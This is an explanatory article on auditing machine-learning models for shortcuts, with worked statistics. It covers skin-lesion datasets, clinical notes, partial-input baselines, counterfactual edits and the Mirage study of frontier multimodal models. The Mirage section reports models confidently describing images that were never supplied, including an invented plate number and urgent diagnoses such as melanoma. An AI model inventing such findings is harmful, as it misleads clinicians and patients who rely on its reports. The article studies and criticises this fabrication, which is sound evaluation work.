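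Conditioning on the label is a mistake when the input causes the label. Suppose that 10% of patients have trauma wounds, that 10% independently have a severe infection, and that patients die only if they have at least one of the two, which is always fatal. An auditor wants to know whether a blood test that detects the infection also contains information about wounds. Among all patients, it contains none. Among those who died, however, every patient without wounds had the infection, compared with 10% of those with wounds. An auditor who looked only at the dead would wrongly conclude that the test detects wounds. Statisticians call death a collider here because both conditions cause it, and conditioning on a collider creates an association between its causes.

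For the skin-lesion classifier, the auditor should therefore condition on labels from biopsies, but not on labels that a dermatologist assigned from the photographs. When the direction is unclear, the auditor can calculate both versions and check whether the ranking changes.

### Cameras before patients

Drenkow and colleagues applied the procedure to the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, a public skin-lesion dataset, leaving out images with missing attributes. The task was to distinguish malignant from benign lesions.

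| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes have nothing to do with the patient. An image's original height can reveal which camera or clinic produced it, and clinics differ in how many cancers they see, so height can correlate with cancer without causing it. The researchers had resized every image to the same size before the test, but the networks could still infer the original height, so resizing does not remove this information.

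Age has a fairly high utility but a low detectability, which is surprising given how much skin changes over a lifetime. Part of the reason may be that the researchers divided ages into 18 five-year bands. Identifying one of 18 equally common bands takes about 4 bits of information, while a network that could only tell the older half of the patients from the younger half would supply 1 bit. That 1 bit might be enough for a classifier to exploit age, so an auditor should try coarse divisions as well as fine ones.

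Skin colour has a utility of zero, which means that it doesn't help predict malignancy in this collection, so a model would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut, even though the networks could detect it moderately well. A model could still miss more cancers on dark skin, for example because it had trained on few photographs of them, and a utility score doesn't measure that. The zero also doesn't carry over to other data. When Pavlak and colleagues audited HAM10000, a smaller collection of skin lesions from two sites, they ranked skin type as the second most worrying attribute, after the source of the data. The presence of a ruler came third and surgical ink marks fourth.

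### Hospital notes and missing values

Written records can reveal their origin too. Drenkow and colleagues audited 5,201 excerpts from hospital notes that annotators had labeled for stigmatising language. Each excerpt contained a trigger word with ten words on either side, and a model had to separate cases such as a patient who "claims" to brush her teeth, which implies doubt, from neutral ones such as insurance "claims". The causal direction is debatable because a doctor's attitude shapes the words, but the annotators chose the label by reading them. The researchers therefore calculated detectability with and without conditioning on the label, and the results differed little.

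The three kinds of label covered doubts about a patient's credibility, remarks about whether patients follow medical advice, and descriptions of their appearance or behaviour. For the last two, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex, so an auditor who checked only the usual demographic attributes would have missed the strongest candidate for a spurious correlation. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could treat patients differently by race or sex without using either attribute directly.

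The researchers audited 34,386 intensive-care records, with 40 features, from the public database MIMIC-III for possible shortcuts in predicting which patients would die. A large share of the most detectable attributes recorded only that a measurement was missing. For example, the data stored a missing temperature as a negative number, which a model can easily detect. Like the ruler, a missing value can reflect a local habit. Where doctors order a blood test only for patients who worry them, a missing result suggests that the patient is in fairly good condition.

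The use of a ventilator and of drugs that raise blood pressure, such as norepinephrine, was also highly detectable. As with the asthma rule, whether a model may use these depends on its purpose. They are good evidence of how ill a patient is, but they also reflect what the doctors had already concluded. The skin-lesion audit could not have found a shortcut based on missing values, because it excluded the images that had them. A developer can avoid this by keeping incomplete records and treating "missing" as another value of each attribute.

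### From utility to a loss of accuracy

A utility of 0.05 corresponds to an attribute that matches the label in about 63% of cases, when both are yes-or-no variables that each split the data in half. Drenkow and colleagues calibrate the scale with an artificial marker to find out how much damage a utility of this size could do.

One experiment adds a marker that any network can detect to the data, such as a watermark at a fixed position in the image or an extra column in a table. At first the marker matches the label in every example, so its utility is 1. Flipping its value in a randomly chosen share of the examples lowers the utility, and a new task model is trained at each level. Each model is tested once with the marker related to the label as it was in training, and once with the relation reversed, so that every benign case has the marker and no malignant case does. The difference between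 the two AUCs is the estimated worst-case drop in performance for an attribute of that utility.

For skin lesions, the loss in AUC was about 0.2 at the utilities of year, height and width, so a classifier with an AUC of 0.9 would drop to about 0.7. Some attributes in the intensive-care data could also lower the AUC by up to about 0.2 if they were fully detectable.

This estimate is pessimistic for real clinics, because a new clinic rarely reverses a correlation. If a clinic measures every lesion, the ruler stops being informative, and the loss should be smaller. Most real attributes are also harder to detect than a watermark. The researchers call the result an approximate upper bound. The actual loss could exceed it, because the calibration uses one marker at a time, whereas a model can combine several weak clues to the same camera.

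There is reasonable evidence that the two scores predict harm. Pavlak and colleagues planted artifacts of varying type and strength in skin-lesion images and measured how far AUC fell when the artifact's relation to the label reversed. Artifacts with higher utility caused larger drops, and among those with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger drops. Their statistical test of visibility recognised 32 of 36 combinations. The four it missed all involved very mild image compression, which also had almost no effect on the task models.

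### Recognising the machine

The artifacts in those experiments were artificial, but ordinary equipment can leave similar traces. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which maps how tissue absorbs light by sending laser pulses into the body and recording the resulting ultrasound. They compared four machines of the same model and found that each had its own quirks, including broken sensors, differences in laser energy and ring-shaped noise.

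The researchers then used calf images from 142 healthy volunteers and 153 people with peripheral artery disease, made on two of the machines. They corrected the known faults, which removed much of the visible difference. A network trained to identify which machine made an image still reached an AUC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 from patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, when these included several wavelengths of light. The remaining differences were evidently spread across the image, so cropping out the obvious flaws would not have removed them.

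To test whether disease classifiers would exploit the trace, the researchers trained them on sets of 96 images. Each set had 48 images from each machine, and 48 of the 96 came from patients. The researchers varied only how the patients were divided between the machines. In one setting, 36 of the 48 images from the first machine came from healthy people and 36 of the 48 from the second came from patients. The correlation between machine and disease then had a strength of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as the correlation between ruler and cancer in the invented skin-lesion data.

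Bender, Knopp and colleagues report in the paper's *Supplementary* that the classifier trained on this set had an AUC of 0.82 on test images with the same imbalance, while a classifier trained on evenly divided images scored 0.76. On test images where the machine was unrelated to the disease, the first classifier scored 0.68 and the second 0.77. When the relation was fully reversed, the first dropped to 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A developer who chose between the two on a test set with the original imbalance would have picked the worse one, so the test set needs its own audit.

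Bender and colleagues found that the bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25. That corresponds to a utility of only 0.046 bits by the formula for mutual information, slightly below the rescaled utilities of year, height and width in the skin-lesion audit. The classifier trained at this level scored 0.77 on test images with the same imbalance and 0.59 when the relation was fully reversed. This loss of 0.18 is close to the 0.2 that the artificial marker gave for skin lesions. The agreement may be partly luck, because there were so few images that the 95% confidence interval for the lower score runs from 0.39 to 0.79. However, the result comes from a different disease, a different technique and a real machine.

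The two machines were also different versions of the model, and only one had the European CE mark, so some of the difference may be between versions rather than between individual machines. Using a single machine would not remove the problem, because sensors wear out and software changes. If a study images its patients one year and its healthy volunteers the next, the age of the equipment predicts the diagnosis.

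These results also depend on how hard the legitimate task is. The machine was much easier to recognise than the disease, and the researchers think this is why the networks learned the shortcut so readily. An attribute with the same utility and detectability might do less harm where the disease is easier to see. Neither score accounts for this, which is another reason to treat the ranking as a list of possible shortcuts.

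### How the ranking can mislead

This kind of audit covers only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues argue that their procedure would automatically find shortcuts that earlier researchers discovered by inspecting X-rays, such as hospital watermarks and chest drains, but it could do so only if the data set had a column for each. Their own audit of skin lesions did not cover rulers because rulers were not among the attributes. The developer of the invented classifier knows the ruler counts only because someone went through the photographs and recorded which ones contained rulers.

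Attributes such as year and image height can be signs of a difference that nobody recorded, but they don't show what it is. It therefore makes sense for a person to look through a random sample of malignant and benign photographs before the audit and list everything that seems to differ. The developer can then estimate each item's utility by having someone record it for a few hundred photographs rather than all 10,000.

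Scoring attributes one at a time can miss a shortcut that depends on two of them. Suppose two clinics contribute equal numbers of images, and half the lesions at each are malignant. One clinic places a ruler beside every malignant lesion and no benign ones, and the other does the opposite. Half the lesions with a ruler are then malignant, as are half of those without, so the ruler's utility is zero. The clinic's utility is also zero. But the diagnosis can be predicted perfectly from the clinic and the presence of a ruler together. An auditor can look for such shortcuts by treating pairs of attributes as single attributes, although the number of pairs grows quickly and some will score well by chance.

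Detection methods also raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for auditing the numerical summaries that trained networks make of medical images, compares 12 methods of finding shortcuts. On synthetic data with no shortcut, three of the methods reported one. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but when the shortcut was weak, only five methods found it. An auditor who requires that much agreement will therefore miss weak shortcuts, and should at least note a forbidden attribute that only a few methods flag.

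A legitimate feature can also score high. Suppose the invented data set also recorded irregular borders, again on 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. With 20% of all lesions malignant, the border's utility would be 0.18 bits, compared with 0.15 for the ruler. The border is also plainly visible, so it would be the bigger risk on the scores alone. Mutual information measures how strong an association is, but not whether it is medically sound or will hold elsewhere. Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the field. Here, the specification already allows the border and forbids the ruler. The developer can now rebalance the photographs or collect new ones, and must in any case test whether the trained classifier uses the ruler.

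Low scores need the same care, because utility is averaged over the whole data set and a rare attribute can score low even if it is strongly associated with the label. Suppose that surgeons' ink appears in 100 of the 10,000 photographs and that 90 of those lesions are malignant (invented figures). The ink's utility is about 0.017 bits, a ninth of the ruler's, which would put it near the bottom of the ranking even though its odds ratio is about 38, nearly three times the ruler's. If the classifier learnt to rely on ink, a clinic that marks every lesion before photographing it could get many false alarms. The auditor should list the odds ratio and the number of photographs beside each utility, and look at rare attributes separately.

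## Withholding part of the input

The simplest way to audit a trained model is to remove the part of the input that the decision should depend on and check whether the model still does well. If a grey rectangle hides the lesion in every photograph, a skin-lesion classifier should do no better than chance, which is an AUC of about 0.5. A higher score means something around the lesion helps predict the label. A model trained or tested without a supposedly necessary part of the input is called a partial-input baseline.

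The rectangle covering the lesion should have the same size and position in every photograph. A patch cut to each lesion's outline would still show the shape of its border, and a patch scaled to the lesion would reveal its size.

An auditor can train a new model on the covered photographs. In the invented data, a new model that detected only rulers would reach the AUC of 0.75 already calculated. It could score higher by also detecting the camera or something else that nobody has recorded, so its score can reflect possible shortcuts that an audit of recorded attributes misses. But this test still audits the data, not the developer's classifier, which was trained with the lesions visible and may have learnt to use them.

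An auditor can also show the covered photographs to the finished classifier. This tests the classifier itself, but on pictures unlike any in its training data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) points out that the result may reflect the model's reaction to a strange input rather than its use of the missing part. For example, a classifier might treat the grey patch as a large, dark lesion and give every photograph the same high score. Its AUC would then drop to 0.5 even if it normally relied on rulers.

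### Half a sentence pair and X-rays without lungs

Partial-input baselines became well known through natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to do this. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and, separately, Poliak and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained models on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, Poliak and colleagues' model was 35 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most common label.

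Newer models exploit the same clues. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports that the language model RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, got 70% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, compared with 91% from both sentences. On MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, Elazar and colleagues reached 61.7% without the premise, while always guessing the most common label would have given 35.4%.

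In *A critic evaluation of methods for COVID-19 automatic detection from X-ray images* (2020), Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each chest X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what was left. The results were similar to those from whole X-rays. They concluded that the usual ways of testing COVID-19 classifiers were unfair, because networks could score well by using patterns in the data sets that were unrelated to the disease.

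All these experiments involved training new models on the remaining input. They showed what models could learn from that input, but not how a model trained on whole X-rays or complete sentence pairs reached its answers.

### Mirage

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, Stanford preprint, March 2026) tested four finished models that were among the best of 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question in six benchmarks about images or videos, three of them medical or biological, once with the images and once without. The prompt without images did not mention that they were missing. The mirage score is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them.

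On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. Some questions contain enough clinical history to suggest a diagnosis, some have implausible wrong options, and others may have been in the training data, since the benchmarks are public. Gemini-3-Pro did better on two of the benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learnt something about those two in particular.

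Ordinary training does little to discourage answering from the text. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their average training loss is

I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image V gives about the answer A to someone who already knows the question Q. If the wording of a yes-or-no question makes one answer 90% likely and the image settles the matter, the image is worth 0.47 bits. If the wording makes one answer 99% likely, the image is worth only 0.08 bits, and a model gains almost nothing by learning to look at it.

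Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows how much the questions and answer options in ReXVQA reveal about the correct answers, but not whether the frontier models used the X-rays. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, because the model was trained on questions from the same benchmark.

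When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 university subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. The researchers suggest that the model has two ways of operating and exploits hidden patterns only when it behaves as though an image were present. This explanation is a guess, and the instruction also asked for a written reason, which may itself have affected accuracy. People who build benchmarks often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess, and this method probably misses some.

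The models rarely objected to the missing images. In a separate test, the researchers asked 200 questions about images that did not exist, such as what number was on a licence plate. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and Gemini-3-Pro supplied a Texas plate number. When asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini-3-Pro often named urgent conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack. This is dangerous in a clinic, where an upload can fail. The invented descriptions are also a reason to be cautious about trusting a model's written reasoning. However, describing a missing image is a different fault from ignoring an image the model was given.

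### Correcting for chance

The mirage score overstates how much a model can do without images, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose that a model scores 60% with images and 45% without, on questions with four options (invented figures). The raw ratio is 45/60 = 75%. A model that learned nothing from the text would still score 25% by guessing, which gives a raw ratio of 42%. Subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies removes this credit:

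(accuracy without − c) / (accuracy with − c) = (45 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 57%.

The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, because guessing is right about 50% of the time. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed without them would have a raw ratio of 71% and a corrected ratio of zero.

Asadi and colleagues report enough figures to calculate both ratios for three of the benchmarks. The table uses 20% as chance accuracy for MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical examinations), which have five options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four.

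| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

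The corrected ratios are still far above zero, so the main finding holds in a weaker form. But the counts published by Asadi and colleagues contradict another of the preprint's claims, that accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy from images in every pairing of model and benchmark. By their counts, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points. The counts may come from a different run than the one behind the claim.

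Chance accuracy is not always one divided by the number of options. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, a single-author preprint, Ovcharov (2026) gave models the four answer options from a Ukrainian examination for judges without the questions. On one set of items, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, apparently better than the 25% expected from guessing. But it chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the items. To account for such habits, Ovcharov calculates chance accuracy by multiplying how often a model picks each position by how often that position is correct, then adding the four products. For Llama this gives 28.7%, only 0.5 percentage points below its actual score.

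### B-Clean

To repair existing benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed ones, and remove whatever else it can answer.
4. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

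They ran the method with GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, without the optional step. It removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro. Accuracy usually fell, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell most on MicroVQA, from 61.5% to 15.4%.

Much of this removal could be due to lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right on 49% of the questions, and among four options on 58%. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. It would discard fewer questions if the models tended to make the same guesses, but three real models are unlikely to agree on everything.

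B-Clean also discards good evidence that a model uses images. Gemini-3-Pro answered about 717 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, and only about 56 of those are among the 240 questions that B-Clean kept. Without images, it answered 335 correctly. So B-Clean removed at least 326 questions that Gemini-3-Pro answered correctly only with the image, because another model answered them correctly without it.

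Each model answered all the remaining questions wrongly without the image, so a model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. This helps explain how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models used in the cleaning. An auditor studying one model can learn more by keeping all the questions and comparing its answers to each with and without the image.

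Cleaning a benchmark with current models may also leave clues that later models can use. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of answer options eight times in random order, without the question, and removed the items it got right at least five times. Guessing would do that well only 2.7% of the time, so luck played a much smaller part than in B-Clean. On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the cleaning, scored 51.5%, and its tendency to choose certain answer positions explained only 25 points of that. These were legal questions without images, so the result doesn't update the mirage scores, but it suggests that stronger models find clues that weaker ones miss.

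### What the model does when the input is present

A model that succeeds without an input may still use that input when it is there. A doctor may guess a diagnosis correctly from the patient's history and still change her mind when she sees the X-ray. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images, and Asadi told Live Science that the models are "very good at interpreting images" (*AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, 2026).

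Srikanth and Rudinger had raised this objection about sentence pairs four years earlier. They compared the hypothesis-only model to a student who can only learn to cheat because the relevant context has been removed. Given the full material, the same student might learn the task properly. To test this, they took examples that a simple or hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise that puts the girl in a green field. In the edited premise she rides through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

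If RoBERTa had ignored the premise, it would have kept its old answer and been wrong on all 300 edited SNLI pairs. It was right on about 73% of them, so it clearly used the premise. Its accuracy was 90% on pairs that changed from contradiction to "follows", but only 42% on those that changed from neutral to "follows". The premise usually outweighed the clues in the hypothesis, but the paper's title slightly overstates the result, since RoBERTa still failed on about a quarter of the edited pairs, compared with 9% of the ordinary test set.

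Changing part of an input is a better test of whether a model uses that part than withholding it. The auditor changes part of an ordinary input so that the right answer changes, then checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Nothing is missing, so the model has no unusual gap to react to. A model that ignores the changed part cannot pass.

Because editing premises by hand is slow, Elazar and colleagues automated the test by replacing the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the right label is "neutral", and they counted how often a model changed an earlier answer of "follows" or "contradicts". Models fine-tuned on MNLI did so in 47 to 82% of cases. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, a baseline that saw only part of the input also did very well, yet models trained on the full input passed the swap test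 at least 97% of the time. The strong performance of a partial-input baseline was therefore a poor predictor of how the full models behaved.

They also tested models that answer questions about photographs. One of them, BLIP, changed its answer in 65% of cases when they replaced the photograph and in 90% when they replaced the question, so it evidently relied on both, but more on the question. Some unchanged answers were legitimate, because the new photograph can happen to have the same right answer. The researchers checked 50 swapped pairs by hand and found this in 8% of them. In SNLI, their assumption that random pairs are neutral held for only 70% of the pairs they checked, so they dropped SNLI. An auditor should also check a sample of swapped pairs by hand before trusting the score.

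In more recent work on images, *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of two open models. The researchers sorted answers that the models had given with the image present. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model said it could not tell without the image. Logistic regression on the residual stream, the running internal state that each layer adds to, distinguished the two kinds with 57 to 75% accuracy on matched pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers hypothesize that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false image that the model constructs internally. Their sorting has the same weakness as the mirage score, because a model may examine the image carefully and arrive at the answer it would have guessed without it.

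Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models with black images, images from an unrelated field, and real images of the right kind that belonged to a different question. The unmodified models answered as if the image were valid in 45 to 88% of cases. Training them to decline reduced this to between 3 and 18%, and most of the remaining failures involved images of the right kind from a different question. The training also made the models refuse some valid images, and four versions of one model refused between 3.5% and 25% of them. A model that always declines when the image is missing has a mirage score of zero, even if it answers from the text whenever an image is present. Auditors will therefore need to swap images as well as withhold them once developers train models to decline.

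For the hypothetical skin-lesion classifier, the auditor could replace a malignant lesion with a benign one and leave the ruler in place. If the prediction stays "malignant", the classifier probably relies on the surroundings. If it changes, the classifier uses the lesion, though perhaps not in the right way. Elazar and colleagues note that a language model that relies only on shared words would pass their test, because random sentence pairs share few words. Similarly, a skin classifier could pass by responding to the lesion but still raise its score whenever a ruler is present, which the auditor can detect only by changing the ruler.

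## Changing one feature at a time

To find out whether a classifier uses the ruler, an auditor can take a photograph without one, add a ruler to a copy and run both versions through the classifier. If f(x) is the score for the original and f(x′) the score for the copy, the shift is

d = f(x′) − f(x).

A counterfactual edit changes one feature and leaves the correct label and, as far as possible, everything else the same. The auditor repeats the edit on a few hundred photographs, averages the shifts in the model's output, and counts the predictions that changed.

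The pairing matters because doctors have reasons for measuring some lesions and not others. Two versions of one photograph share the same lesion size, patient age and clinic, while separate photographs with and without rulers may differ in any of these, and any such difference could explain a gap in scores.

### What the answer should do

The specification already defines how the output should respond to each change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a framework for testing language programs. It uses metamorphic testing, an idea from software engineering. Engineers who can't easily say what a program's output should be can often say how it should change when the input changes.

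In an invariance test, the output should stay the same when the input is changed. Replacing one place name with another in a review, or adding a typing error, should not change whether a model classifies the review as positive. The test checks counterfactual invariance on a sample of inputs. In a directional expectation test, the output should move in a known direction. The pneumonia model that lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma would have failed a test of whether asthma raised it.

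Neither test needs labels, since both compare two outputs of the same model. A clinic could run them on new photographs without waiting for biopsy results. But a model that gives every input the same output passes every invariance test. CheckList therefore also has minimum functionality tests, which are small sets of simple labelled examples that each check one ability. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to large language models.

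Other edits should change the answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) proposed that people who know a task make small changes to a test example and label the results, as Srikanth and Rudinger later did with the girl and her ox. The original and its variants form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. If a set contains a cow in a pasture and a camel in the same pasture, a model that follows the background answers "cow" both times, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero. Consistency also drops as sets get larger. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently for each picture, is consistent on 81% of pairs but only 66% of sets of four, so scores are comparable only between sets of equal size.

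### Ink and scale bars

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) provide some of the clearest evidence about skin-lesion classifiers. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, they photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical ink on the skin. They gave the pictures to a convolutional network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They also cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

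| Photographs | Melanomas found (of 23) | False alarms (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink raised the false-alarm rate from 16% to 54%. The AUC dropped much less, because it depends only on how lesions rank against each other, and ink raised the scores of melanomas too. If ink had added the same amount to every score, the AUC would not have changed, even if more patients were sent for needless surgery. An auditor should therefore count verdicts at the threshold the clinic will use.

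Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was common on the melanomas in the training data. If the ink were the only problem, cropping it out should have brought the false alarms back to about 17, but they fell to 3. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture, and one of those changes apparently helped. Cropping the unmarked photographs in the same way would have separated the effect of cropping from the effect of removing the ink.

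Two years later, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) ran a real version of the ruler test in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, a market-approved network misclassified 13 moles as malignant. Four of the six bars increased this to at least 60, and with the worst bar the network classified all 107 moles as malignant. It still missed at least one melanoma with every bar.

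The other two bars caused no significant increase, so an auditor who tested only one of those would have missed the effect. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) reports that adding a black frame switched 197 of 884 lesions to "malignant", while rulers changed the scores little on average. The size of an object can reverse its effect. In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022), wide frames usually pushed predictions towards "malignant" and thin ones towards "benign". An average over all frames could hide both effects, so a ruler test needs several designs, sizes and positions, with a separate result for each.

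### Subtracting a neutral edit

The specification compares the ruler with a neutral edit, in case the classifier reacts to the pasting itself. Winkler and colleagues' two harmless scale bars show that an added object did not by itself disrupt that network's classifications, but the auditor has to check this for any other classifier.

Suppose the developer of the invented skin-lesion classifier takes 400 photographs of benign lesions without rulers and makes two copies of each, adding a ruler to one and a plain object of the same size in the same place to the other. The invented results follow.

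| Version | "Malignant" verdicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2.5% |
| Neutral object | 18 | 4.5% |
| Ruler | 90 | 22.5% |

The ruler raises the rate by 20 percentage points and the neutral object raises it by 2, so the ruler's effect beyond the neutral edit is 18 points. The specification allows at most 2 points, so the classifier fails.

The increase from 10 to 90 is a net figure. With the ruler, 82 verdicts changed to "malignant" and 2 changed back to "benign". The other 316 did not change and so say nothing about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that changed:

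χ² = (|82 − 2| − 1)² / (82 + 2) = 74.3.

If the ruler were equally likely to change a verdict in either direction, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

That calculation compares the ruler version with the original photograph, but the pass mark compares it with the neutral edit. The totals don't show how many lesions got different verdicts in the ruler version and the neutral edit, but the number must lie between 72 and 108. Even at 108, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point effect runs from about 13 to 23 points, well above the limit.

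Subtracting the neutral effect makes sense here because it is small. If the plain object had produced 70 malignant verdicts, the classifier would be reacting to any foreign object or to the edges left by pasting. The developer should also erase rulers from images of cancers, because a classifier that relies on rulers may miss a cancer that nobody measured.

### UNMASK

An auditor can edit only the features that someone has thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for text classifiers and tried it on BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on the sentence pairs of MNLI. Their procedure has five steps:

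1. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without the labels and proposes surface patterns. Each comes with a rule that a computer can run, for example whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not".
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description. After repairs, and after merging near-duplicates, 172 of 625 proposals remained.
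3. A statistical screen looks for associations between rules and labels in 70% of a sample of 5,000 examples, with a correction for the large number of tests. A rule survives only if its association appears again in the other 30%. The ten best rules go forward.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same. Running the rule again confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being told what it should be.
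5. A paired test compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. Ravuru and Srivastava count the rule as a shortcut if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Their opening example is the word "never", which they say has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction in MNLI, but their tables give that figure for a rule covering 21 negation words, including "never". The odds ratio describes the sentences, not the model. Removing the negations from 421 examples lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by about 8 points on average, which is evidence that BERT uses the words.

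The paired test confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Three of the nine are versions of word overlap and five concern negations or absolute words such as "always", so BERT had perhaps three distinct shortcuts. With the same edits, three rules about negations and absolute words shifted BERT by 7 to 10 points but RoBERTa by less than 3. All ten rules had passed a screen that takes less work for both models, which checked whether a model over-predicts a label on unedited examples where the rule applies but the label is wrong. That screen alone would have made RoBERTa look as dependent on those three rules as BERT.

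The rule that failed for both models had the highest odds ratio, 10. It applies when the premise contains a word like "always" and the hypothesis a word like "never". Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this rule is weak evidence for it. The test had only 27 pairs, and BERT's average drop was 7.4 points, about the same as for the confirmed negation rule. The drop was slightly larger than the negation rule's relative to the spread of the individual shifts (0.32 standard deviations against 0.28). An effect the size of the negation rule's would probably also have failed with so few pairs, so the result is better described as undecided.

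For sentiment, the test confirmed none of the rules it could check, five on one collection of film reviews and eight on another. The rules covered words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are what the task measures. But BERT could still be using them. An edited review had to stay negative, so it presumably kept other signs of displeasure, and a model that used all of these signs would hardly change its output when one was removed.

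On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the test confirmed all ten rules for both models. Six of the rules contained words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations, as with the abuse filter that penalises the word "lesbian". The largest shift, about 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are a good reason to call a comment toxic and would belong among the allowed inputs.

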